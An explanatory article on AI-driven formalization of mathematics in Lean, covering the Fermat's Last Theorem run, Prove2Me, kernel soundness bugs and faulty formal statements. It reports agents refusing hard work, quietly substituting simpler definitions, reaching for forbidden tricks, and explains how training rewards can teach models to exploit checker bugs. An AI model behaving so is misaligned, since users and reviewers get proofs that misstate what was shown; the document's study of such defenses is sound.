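Autoformalization is formalization done by AI. AlphaProof's team used it only to translate statements, but by late 2025 AI systems could also formalize whole proofs. In September 2025 the startup Math Inc. formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. People helped when the system got stuck, and *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) classes the project as a hybrid of manual and automatic work.

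A few months later, the computer scientist Josef Urban used an AI agent on an ordinary subscription to formalize a topology textbook by James Munkres in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant (Urban 2026, *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*). Whenever the agent's screen had not changed for 60 seconds, a script sent the agent the same short prompt, which told it to reread a file of rules and keep working. Urban estimates that this happened between 1,000 and 2,000 times. In the two weeks to January 4, 2026, the agent wrote about 130,000 lines, for about $100.

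Urban wrote almost none of the mathematics, but he supervised the agent closely. The rules file went through 14 versions. One rule forbids throwing away finished work, because the agent had once discarded 9,000 lines. The agent sometimes formalized a special case where the book had a general definition, and Urban had to tell it to find and fix these substitutions. When he asked it to concentrate on one well-known theorem, Urysohn's lemma, it started trying tricks that the rules forbade, and he had to remind it to follow the rules.

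Urban and several colleagues then formalized all 39 sections of the same textbook in Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports 85,472 lines in 24 days of work, with about 83 percent of the interaction automated. People intervened mostly to correct the agent's habits, such as choosing easy goals.

In May 2026, Rammal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released ATLAS, a library made by running thousands of agents on 26 textbooks. It has over 45,000 definitions and theorems in about 500,000 lines of Lean. People did nothing during the run for some books, while for others they sent a few messages a day with general advice, such as breaking a difficult task into lemmas.

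The agents formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 statements in these books, or 71 percent. They formalized 175 of the 177 statements in the real analysis book but only 40 percent of those in the book on Lie groups. The hard statements often needed definitions and lemmas that neither Mathlib nor the book supplied in detail. Some agents refused to build them, arguing that the task was too difficult. Others replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold, with a much simpler definition, which spoiled the theorems that depended on it. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests of several leading models on 341 tasks. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

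### Why the first Fermat attempts failed

Fermat's Last Theorem needs a great many such definitions. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic who also leads a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far Claude could get with it. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from the Columbia lab behind the software that solved the problem, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and did the same work twice.

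Not counting automatically generated boilerplate, about 7 percent of the final proof comes from these attempts. That is roughly 735,000 lines, more than the whole of Flyspeck.

The team then moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group had built for large formalizations. It resembles a blueprint, with AI agents proving the linked statements. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the platform with a theorem about hypercubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. A hypercube of dimension n has 2ⁿ corners, one for each string of n bits, and an edge joins two corners if their strings differ in one bit. Huang's theorem is that any set of more than half the corners has a member with at least √n neighbors in the set. In an ordinary cube, for example, any five of the eight corners include one that is next to at least two of the others.

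The proof uses a matrix that records the edges of the hypercube, and three lemmas about eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space:

- The matrix has eigenvalues √n and −√n, each occurring 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
- If one keeps only m of the matrix's N rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the (1 + N − m)th largest of the original.
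- Some corner in the chosen set has at least as many neighbors in the set as the largest eigenvalue of the set's own matrix.

Here N is 2ⁿ, and m can be 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, the smallest number that is more than half. Then 1 + N − m is 2ⁿ⁻¹. If Δ is the largest number of neighbors, μ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix, and the λs are the eigenvalues of the original in descending order, the lemmas give

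$$\Delta \;\ge\; \mu_1 \;\ge\; \lambda_{2^{n-1}} = \sqrt{n}$$

On Prove2Me, an agent can write this deduction in Lean before anyone has proved the lemmas. Chen and colleagues call the result a proof-sketch. Each unproved lemma becomes a task, which another agent can split up again. Once every lemma has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents working on the same files interfere with each other. Prove2Me stores every statement separately from its proofs, and no one can edit a statement after submission. An agent can therefore work on a lemma without downloading the theorem that needs it. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for existing results before adding new ones.

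If a statement is false, an agent can submit a proof of its negation. In the hypercube project, one agent's sketch relied on a lemma that another agent disproved this way. The first agent then submitted a corrected version with the missing boundary condition.

People who start a project on the public platform have to confirm its main theorem, the definitions the theorem uses and the most important lemmas. They don't have to review the other lemmas, because a badly chosen lemma cannot make Lean accept a false proof of the main theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem suits this arrangement because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a person can check it in a minute. The statements of many theorems in modern research rely on a long series of definitions, and somebody has to check all of them.

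### Eleven days in August

The proof starts by supposing that a solution exists, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. This solution can be used to construct an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) called the Frey curve. Wiles's argument shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Ken Ribet then produces another modular form at what number theorists call level 2. No forms of the required kind exist at level 2, so the solution cannot exist. Applying Ribet's theorem also requires a result of Barry Mazur about the Frey curve, and Wiles's argument starts from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell.

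Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the run:

| Day | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1 (August 7) | Agents prove the existence of the special primes that Taylor and Wiles used to repair the proof |
| 2 | They complete Wiles's switch between the primes 3 and 5, and reach about 2,100 theorems |
| 5 | They prove the case of Mazur's result that the proof needs |
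| 6 | They pass 10,000 theorems |
| 8 | They prove the central step of Ribet's theorem |
| 11 (August 17) | They prove the Langlands–Tunnell case at 11:05 a.m. and the last open statement at about 10 p.m. |

The agents often overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of Day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's result, but they finished it that evening. On Day 10, they completed a step of the Langlands–Tunnell argument in just over two hours, after estimating that it would take weeks. An agent had already proved most of the difficult part for another purpose without noticing the connection.

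Before agents worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. Otherwise agents could have spent days trying to prove a false lemma, or built other work on it. On Day 9 an agent found a false statement, and less than three hours later the agents had corrected it and proved everything in that branch.

The checks were not always reliable. On the last evening, an agent objected to a lemma that another agent had approved. The approval relied on the rule that if two maps become equal after multiplication by r, they were equal to begin with. This can fail for objects whose points can be added, as on a clock face, where doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6. The agent that had approved the lemma rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Another time, an agent found a counterexample by calculating a case for which the first reviewer had only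 given an argument.

The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean, not counting Mathlib. Dozens of agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce it, or about 460 per line. The agents ran on an internal Anthropic model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, so the team compiled them all as one project. Comparator confirmed that the code proves the intended statement from Lean's three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Fermat project at Imperial College, also compiled the code and ran comparator.

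It is hard to tell how much of the success came from Prove2Me and how much from the model. Chen and colleagues note the same problem in their own results, because newer projects used both better models and the new platform. The failed attempts suggest that organizing the work mattered, but the final run also benefited from what those attempts had produced.

### What people contributed

Anthropic says that people wrote no mathematics during the run. They did provide the following, either directly or through earlier work:

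- the goal theorem, in one line of Lean
- occasional priorities and encouragement, such as Peng's message that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority"
- Mathlib, which supplied the basic definitions and theorems
- 106 files that the agents adapted from the Imperial College project and from flt-regular, an earlier formalization of some cases of the theorem
- the Imperial College blueprint's plan for the opening reduction
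- a 1995 exposition of the proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which the agents followed for the main argument

The adapted files make up less than 0.2 percent of the 60,474 files in the proof, but their importance is out of proportion to their number. Buzzard explains on Xena that the new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. Mathematicians had already formalized the theorem for odd "regular" primes, which include all the smaller ones, so the two results cover every case. Some of the files from Imperial College deal with a central part of Wiles's argument.

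Agents also used what the model had learned from the mathematical literature. One agent recalled that the prime 5 needs special care in Taylor and Wiles's argument, but not why. It worked out the reason from results it partly recalled and concluded that the difficulty did not affect this proof. This would have been much harder for a theorem that few people had written about, but mathematicians have been explaining and simplifying the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for 30 years.

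The agents also had less to prove than a general library would require, because this argument needs only special cases of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell. They proved only those cases, which limits how other people can reuse the code.

AI agents can now formalize a very long proof without guidance from mathematicians, at least when the proof is well documented and the final statement is easy to check. They have not shown that they can do the same for a proof that exists only as a sketch or has a serious gap.

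Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result. He was already 99.9 percent sure of the proof, and he believes most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he can tell, the agents faithfully followed the early literature and added nothing to it.

He is much more excited about what it means for formalization. If agents can formalize thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days, he expects mathematicians to start formalizing new research as they produce it. He also expects formalization to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly written down, including papers in the Langlands program, the part of number theory whose literature worries him most. He wonders whether Anthropic spent more than the value of his grant.

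Smaller projects can be much cheaper. In a separate experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. Chen and colleagues report that six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines for about $400 in subscriptions. Meta researchers had earlier used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines from a combinatorics textbook. The books, models and ways of counting costs differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how far costs have fallen.

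### How fast is 13 million lines in 11 days?

The agents averaged about 1.2 million lines a day. At Flyspeck's average of 25,000 lines per person-year, each day's output would have taken 47 person-years.

This greatly exaggerates the difference. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are boilerplate. The agents also wrote each proof in isolation, so they repeatedly proved many things that a person would normally prove once. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude estimates that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and that one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

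Counting lines also penalizes people for improving a proof. Hales shortened the argument for the Kepler conjecture, which reduced Flyspeck's line count. The Fermat agents had no comparable reason to keep their code short. Lines of HOL Light and Lean are not equivalent either.

Pages of ordinary mathematics are a better unit, though still a rough one. At Hales's 2008 rate of a week per page, 2,000 pages would take one person nearly 40 years. If Buzzard is right that the Fermat proof covers thousands of pages, the agents did several decades of one person's work in 11 days.

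### Formalizing a paper of one's own

Most mathematicians who use these tools want to check their own papers. Lukas Liehr, David Muñoz-Lahoz and Mitchell Taylor published a guide for them on November 20, 2026. When the three started formalizing their papers in February and March, they had to design special workflows for the AI. Liehr and colleagues say that this is now largely unnecessary. Their guide takes a mathematician through these steps:

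1. Install Lean and Mathlib.
2. Learn to read formal statements.
3. Set up a coding agent, an AI program that can edit files and run Lean.
4. Use a basic set of prompts to have the agent formalize the paper.
5. Check that the agent has formalized the right results, and tidy the code for other people.

The mathematician does not need to know much about computers. In a companion guide, *Autoformalize your Math*, Muñoz-Lahoz starts with how to use a terminal and warns that readers with a background in computer science will find most chapters "offensively easy".

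In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, describes the prompts he uses. He puts several accounts of a proof in a folder and asks one agent to find the version that will be easiest to formalize. Another agent turns that version into a blueprint. A third manages up to 12 others, which write the Lean code and check each other's work. Armstrong uses a cheap model for most of the writing. It gets about 80 percent right, and more capable models fix the rest. Early in the project, the agents write the most important statements in Lean and "freeze" them, so that no agent can later make a theorem easier to prove by changing its statement.

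With this method, Armstrong formalized a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours. In two other projects, each lasting about 48 hours, he and his collaborators formalized well-known theorems about the equations of fluid flow. He recommends a $200-a-month subscription, ideally two, and a server with many processors.

Liehr and colleagues recommend their basic prompts for papers that have fewer than 150 pages and are self-contained apart from what is in Mathlib. If a proof cites a result that nobody has formalized, the agents have to formalize that result too, and the cited paper may depend on others. The researchers' guide also offers advice for longer papers. It is meant for people who want to know whether a theorem is correct, not for those who want to write code for Mathlib.

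Some mathematicians use formalization while they are still working on a proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that a paper of over 100 pages in his field usually has five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. Formalizing each part as he goes gives him a checkpoint, so he can take more risks with the next one.

Others want more control over how the agents divide up the argument. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the mathematician outlines the proof in ordinary language. In the paper's case study, the agent followed the outline closely and needed one substantive correction.

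Authors don't have to read the proofs that the agents write, but they do have to read the statements. Taylor found that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to do this confidently. He and his colleagues practiced with a game in which an AI model wrote two Lean versions of a theorem, one of them with a subtle mistake, and they had to find it. The following example adds a mistake to a theorem from the guide, that the geometric mean of two nonnegative numbers is at most their ordinary average:

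```
theorem means (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) (h : x = y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The conclusion is correct, but the hypothesis `h` restricts the theorem to the case where the two numbers are equal. Both sides then equal x, so there is almost nothing to prove. An agent could replace `sorry` with a valid proof and Lean would accept it, so the author has to notice the extra hypothesis.

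Agents still make mistakes of this kind when they formalize research papers. In *Paper2Lean* (Liang, 2026), a group of agents formalized 20 papers on optimization. All 20 projects compiled with no `sorry`, but people had to review them and correct places where the Lean code did not match the paper.

Sometimes a paper is ambiguous, and only the mathematician who wrote it can say what it was supposed to mean. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops to ask the mathematician whenever a statement has more than one possible reading. The system can suggest how to repair a gap, but the mathematician decides on any change that could affect the paper's claims.

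## Can the checking software be wrong?

An author who reads the statements and relies on Lean to check the proofs is trusting software, and software has bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and a second checker written by a different programmer both accepted an incorrect disproof of a famous conjecture.

Anyone who accepts a theorem because it was "checked in Lean" is trusting several things at once:

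| What one has to trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The logic | Lean's rules could themselves allow a proof of a false statement |
| The kernel program | A programming mistake could make the kernel accept a term that breaks the rules |
| The compiler, runtime and hardware | The kernel's code could be right, but the computer could run it wrongly |
| The axioms | The proof could use `sorryAx` or some other axiom besides the standard three |
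| The build | The code that someone compiled could differ from the code that people read, or could tamper with Lean while it runs |

A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of something false, and one is enough to make every statement provable. For example, Lean has a statement `True` with a trivial proof, and a statement `False` that should have none. If a kernel's programmer forgot to check the second half of a pair, the kernel would accept a pair of the trivial proof and nonsense as a proof of `True ∧ False`. One standard rule extracts `False` from that, and another derives any statement from `False`.

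### A flaw in the theory or in the program?

If the flaw is in the theory, every correctly written kernel will accept the false proof, so a second kernel won't help. Other systems have had flaws of this kind. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard showed that the theory was inconsistent. Lean avoids that problem by arranging types in levels, each of which belongs to the next. If the flaw is only in the program, another program implementing the same theory has a good chance of rejecting the proof.

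The main evidence for Lean's theory is a translation into set theory. The translation assigns a set M(t) to every type t and an object M(e) to every expression e, so that whenever the rules give e the type t,

$$M(e) \in M(t)$$

The statement `False` becomes the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members. Lean's rules therefore cannot prove `False`, as long as the set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel's work implies that a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency, so some such assumption is unavoidable.

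Mario Carneiro gave an argument of this kind for Lean 3, the previous version. It assumes the standard axioms of set theory plus "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, mainly for speed, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Two of the additions also changed the theory enough that the old consistency proof no longer directly applied.

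The compiler and runtime can fail too. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which Claude spent a night attacking a file-compression library written in Lean. In about 105 million runs on malformed input, it found a memory bug in Lean's own runtime.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

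On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of it, produced with AI assistance. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

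*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the two checkers had failed for different reasons. Lean's kernel skipped a check. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before the report on Lean, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. De Moura considers the Lean bug a mistake in the program, not a flaw in the theory. A third kernel, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because Carneiro had copied the design of that part.

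Kumar believes the two bugs surfaced so close together by coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, suggested instead that models had just become good enough to find such bugs.

Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, Lean (2026) released a fix for a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda caught all the mistakes he found. Lean (2026) lists twelve kernel changes in its notes for the August 10 release. Five fix soundness bugs, and the rest are mostly precautions. Two of the five bugs could also make comparator accept an invalid proof if it ran without an independent kernel.

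De Moura's second postmortem, published on August 24, covered the wider bug hunt. The September version of Lean fixed three more soundness problems, which Lean (2026) says were found through adversarial testing with AI. That month Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a flaw outside the kernel that made the editor mark a false proof as checked.

Lean is not unusually buggy. People using AI found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel in early 2026, and Rocq's developers have long kept a public list of critical bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz case, points out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

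### Why rewards put more pressure on a checker

Most of these bugs would never affect an honest author. De Moura says that the July bug and the ones Selsam found can be reached only through metaprogramming, code that gives instructions to Lean itself instead of stating and proving theorems in the usual way. An accidental mistake in a proof is unlikely to take the exact form that a faulty kernel would accept.

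A model in training attempts far more proofs than a person does, and it learns from whatever Lean accepts. Suppose one attempt in ten million triggers a bug. A person who writes a thousand proofs would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. A training run with a billion attempts would trigger it about 100 times, even if the model learned nothing during the run.

But training can teach a model to exploit a bug in the checker. In the training scheme that compares eight attempts at the same statement, suppose the statement is too hard for the model, so seven attempts fail and the eighth passes only by exploiting a bug. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the exploit gets a weight of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.6. When two of the eight attempts pass, each success gets a weight of only 1.7. The exploit therefore gets the most reinforcement on problems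 the model cannot solve, and on false statements only an exploit can be rewarded.

There is little evidence so far that AI agents exploit bugs in Lean unprompted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to do so unless someone asked it to, and that the cases that looked otherwise were publicity stunts. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a joint post by two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, describes the Collatz disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company. Max is less reassured than Breitner. He thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them, or whether some turned up because a model was cheating in training. Either way, a developer who trains models on Lean's verdicts would be unwise to wait for a clear case before guarding against such exploits.

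### Comparator and sandboxes

Lean normally runs an author's tactics in the same process as the kernel, the program that checks the proof, so hostile code can interfere with the check. In a Zulip thread (Ullrich and Wieser, 2023), Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich called this arrangement inherently problematic and recommended external checkers as the best defense. Rute (2025) asked for a secure tool that would compare a proof with a trusted statement and a fixed list of axioms. He wanted any false acceptance by the tool to be treated as seriously as a kernel bug.

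Comparator does this job. The user puts the theorem in a trusted challenge file, with `sorry` as its proof, and supplies a list of permitted axioms. The AI system's work goes in a separate solution file. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where code cannot reach the rest of the computer, and exports the result as plain data that cannot run anything. It then compares the exported theorem with the trusted one and has the kernel check the exported proof. Lean also offers nanoda as an optional second kernel. If the solution file redefined `IsEven` with a 3 in place of the 2, the theorem would look right on the page, but comparator would detect the mismatch.

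Since October 2026, Lean has also included a command called `lake check`, which exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it uses four kernels besides the official one. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary version might give a wrong answer.

Several kernels are safer than one, but the added protection is hard to quantify. If two kernels each miss a random error one time in a thousand, and do so independently, both will miss it one time in a million. But someone looking for a way past both does not pick errors at random, as the Collatz disproof showed, and kernels that share a design can share a bug. A greater variety of kernels helps, and anyone can submit one to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that had 36 checkers by December. Lean (2026) notes that disagreements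 between two kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone.

### A kernel with a proof

Breitner wanted a checker that could not have such bugs. In late July he began work with Claude on a program that would use set theory to justify each step of each proof as it went along. The program handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical.

His next checker, con-leche, has a proof that covers every run in advance, as Gonthier's program for the four color theorem does. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof guarantees that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, a translation like the one above. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, using about 31 percent fewer instructions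 than the official kernel.

The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. It also relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Because Claude wrote the proof, it would count as potentially malicious under Lean's manual until somebody reviews it. The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, not the Lean compiler and runtime that the running program depends on.

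To deal with the last problem, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The result, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that the same compiler or runtime bug would affect both versions.

### Buzzard's four questions

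Few readers will want to study all of this before deciding whether to believe a theorem. Kevin Buzzard gives a shorter procedure in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on November 12. He intends it for any Lean project, and especially for AI-generated ones:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? A person has to read it, along with any definitions that Mathlib does not supply.
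2. Does the code compile? It should run in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files.
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? Comparator can test this, and also whether the proof uses any axioms beyond the permitted ones.
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel? Up-to-date independent kernels are the best test.

Even the second question can be hard to answer. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He says nobody has yet answered all four questions for many of the results OpenAI released in October, though he has no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

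Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Every kernel accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled in the current version of Lean, and because of a change in Lean's own library, eight theorems now listed an axiom that they did not use according to the site. In thirteen places, the site's text overstated what its files proved. The sample is only one small website, but every part of the audit except the kernels found a problem.

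### How much doubt remains?

If a proof passes comparator and current versions of all these kernels, there is very little doubt about its logic. A false theorem could get through only if set theory were inconsistent, if several programs each had a separate mistake that made them miss the same false step, or if something they share, such as the export step or the hardware, were faulty. A refereed paper of the same length leaves much more room for error. A sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel catches, led OpenAI to retract three of the October papers that came without Lean code. The bugs of 2026 do not seem to have damaged existing mathematics, since con-leche accepts all of Mathlib.

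The largest AI-generated proofs are the hardest to recheck, so their correctness is less certain. De Moura says the current method of exporting a project to external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. One recent project has over 50 million lines, about four times as many as the Fermat proof. A person would also struggle to find a bug in that much code.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts within a year of their post. An AI-generated proof counts only if it passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and its flaw stays hidden for at least 48 hours. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, also expects AI systems to find and exploit more bugs. He is betting against Max because such exploits tend to be fragile and need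 conspicuous code, and experts can inspect an exported proof in many ways without running anything hostile. The bet also covers a valid proof of a subtly wrong statement, a possibility Thomas admits he has thought less about.

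## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof assistant can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement without any bug or cheating. A formal statement is faithful if it means what the mathematician intended. Only people can check this, and they find many mistakes when they do.

### How a statement goes wrong

In Xena Project's November post, Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. With the variables in a different order, it is:

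```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which refutes the statement. The definition still compiles, because a false statement is a perfectly good statement. The repair is to require positive numbers:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
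    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the first version and a prover could easily disprove it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is harder to notice, because the proof assistant still accepts the proof.

Arithmetic causes many mistakes of both kinds. Functions in Lean return a value for every input, so the library supplies a default value where ordinary mathematics has none. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give three examples: 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, 2/0 is 0, and the square root of −1 is 0 for real numbers. These conventions are harmless to people who remember them, but they change what some simple statements mean:

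| Lean statement | Ordinary reading | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a` | true | false, because 2 − 3 + 3 is 0 + 3 |
| `∀ a b : ℕ, a - b ≥ 0` | false, because 2 − 3 is negative | true, because subtraction stops at 0 |
| `∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1` | true wherever the fraction makes sense | false, because 0/0 is 0 |
| `∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0` | false | true, because x can be 0 |

A theorem can also have a hypothesis that nothing satisfies. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a case from Google DeepMind's collection of research problems in Lean, released in May 2025. A contributor defined polynomials with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. The polynomial x² + x + 1 should qualify, but Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficient of x³ here is 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem starting "if f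 has odd coefficients" would have been true, whatever its conclusion. The corrected definition applies the requirement only to coefficients up to the polynomial's degree.

A formalizer can copy the source exactly and still get the statement wrong. One of the mathematician Ben Green's open problems is about two sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether there must be a member of one set and a member of the other whose sum is composite. The literal answer is no, because when N is 1, both sets must be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Any expert would understand that Green meant large N, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 up.

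The kernel cannot detect any of these, because the sentence in the paper is not one of its inputs. An author can include the sentence in the file as a comment, but the kernel does not receive comments.

### How common are misstatements?

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) made a detailed comparison by hand of the formal statements in miniF2F, the best-known benchmark, with the original problems, and found errors in about 40 percent of the statements. Most of the problems had become simpler in Lean than intended. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) offers a partial explanation. The benchmark's creators intended it only for testing provers on formal statements, and the ordinary-language versions came after the release. Several corrected versions now exist, but papers often don't specify which one their scores come from, so the scores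 are hard to compare across papers.

To find mistakes automatically, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for patterns such as division by something that could be zero. They ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. Many of these are harmless, because a warning only means that the program couldn't rule out a mistake on its own. For 398 warnings, the programs could prove that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Half of those come from ProverBench, which declares 199 of its problems as axioms, so a prover could "solve" such a problem by citing it.

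Programs like these miss most of the defects that human readers find. In one widely used version of miniF2F, they proved only six of the 488 statements defective. A statement that is too easy is neither false nor empty, so finding the mistake requires comparing it with the original problem. The audit did not cover PutnamBench. Provers have solved every problem in it, so its statements are presumably all provable, but some could still be easier than the exam questions.

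Errors in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with proven defects and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible to prove. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, the provers' scores fell after people repaired many statements that had been too weak.

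For research mathematics, the most detailed records come from *Formal Conjectures*. The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and its contributors had corrected 291 misstatements:

| Cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The formalizer misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis | 140 |
| The formalizer overlooked how Lean defines something | 103 |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 |
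| Someone had repeated the problem incorrectly in the literature | 15 |
| The formalizer misused Lean's notation, for example by misplacing a bracket | 9 |
| The source had a mathematical error | 1 |

These were only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A later audit covered 100 statements, none of them open problems. It combined earlier corrections with human and AI-assisted checks and found that at least 14 statements were unfaithful to their sources. Of these, seven differed slightly but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak.

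Even if only 3 percent of the formal statements are too weak, they can account for most of a prover's apparent discoveries, because provers find weak statements much easier than real open problems. Suppose that 3 percent of the 1,642 open conjectures, about 49, are too weak, and that a new prover solves all of those and 1 percent of the rest, about 16. Three quarters of its apparent discoveries would then be misstatements. The collection's maintainers therefore inspect every reported solution of an open problem by hand, and they mostly find misstatements.

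Error rates are harder to give for AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts sort the failures of several such systems on miniF2F. Wrong or incomplete statements made up 57 percent of failures for Kimina's translator, 17.5 percent for Herald, another translator, and 6.5 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. These percentages do not show which system is most accurate, because a system whose code often fails to compile will have a smaller share of wrong statements among its failures.

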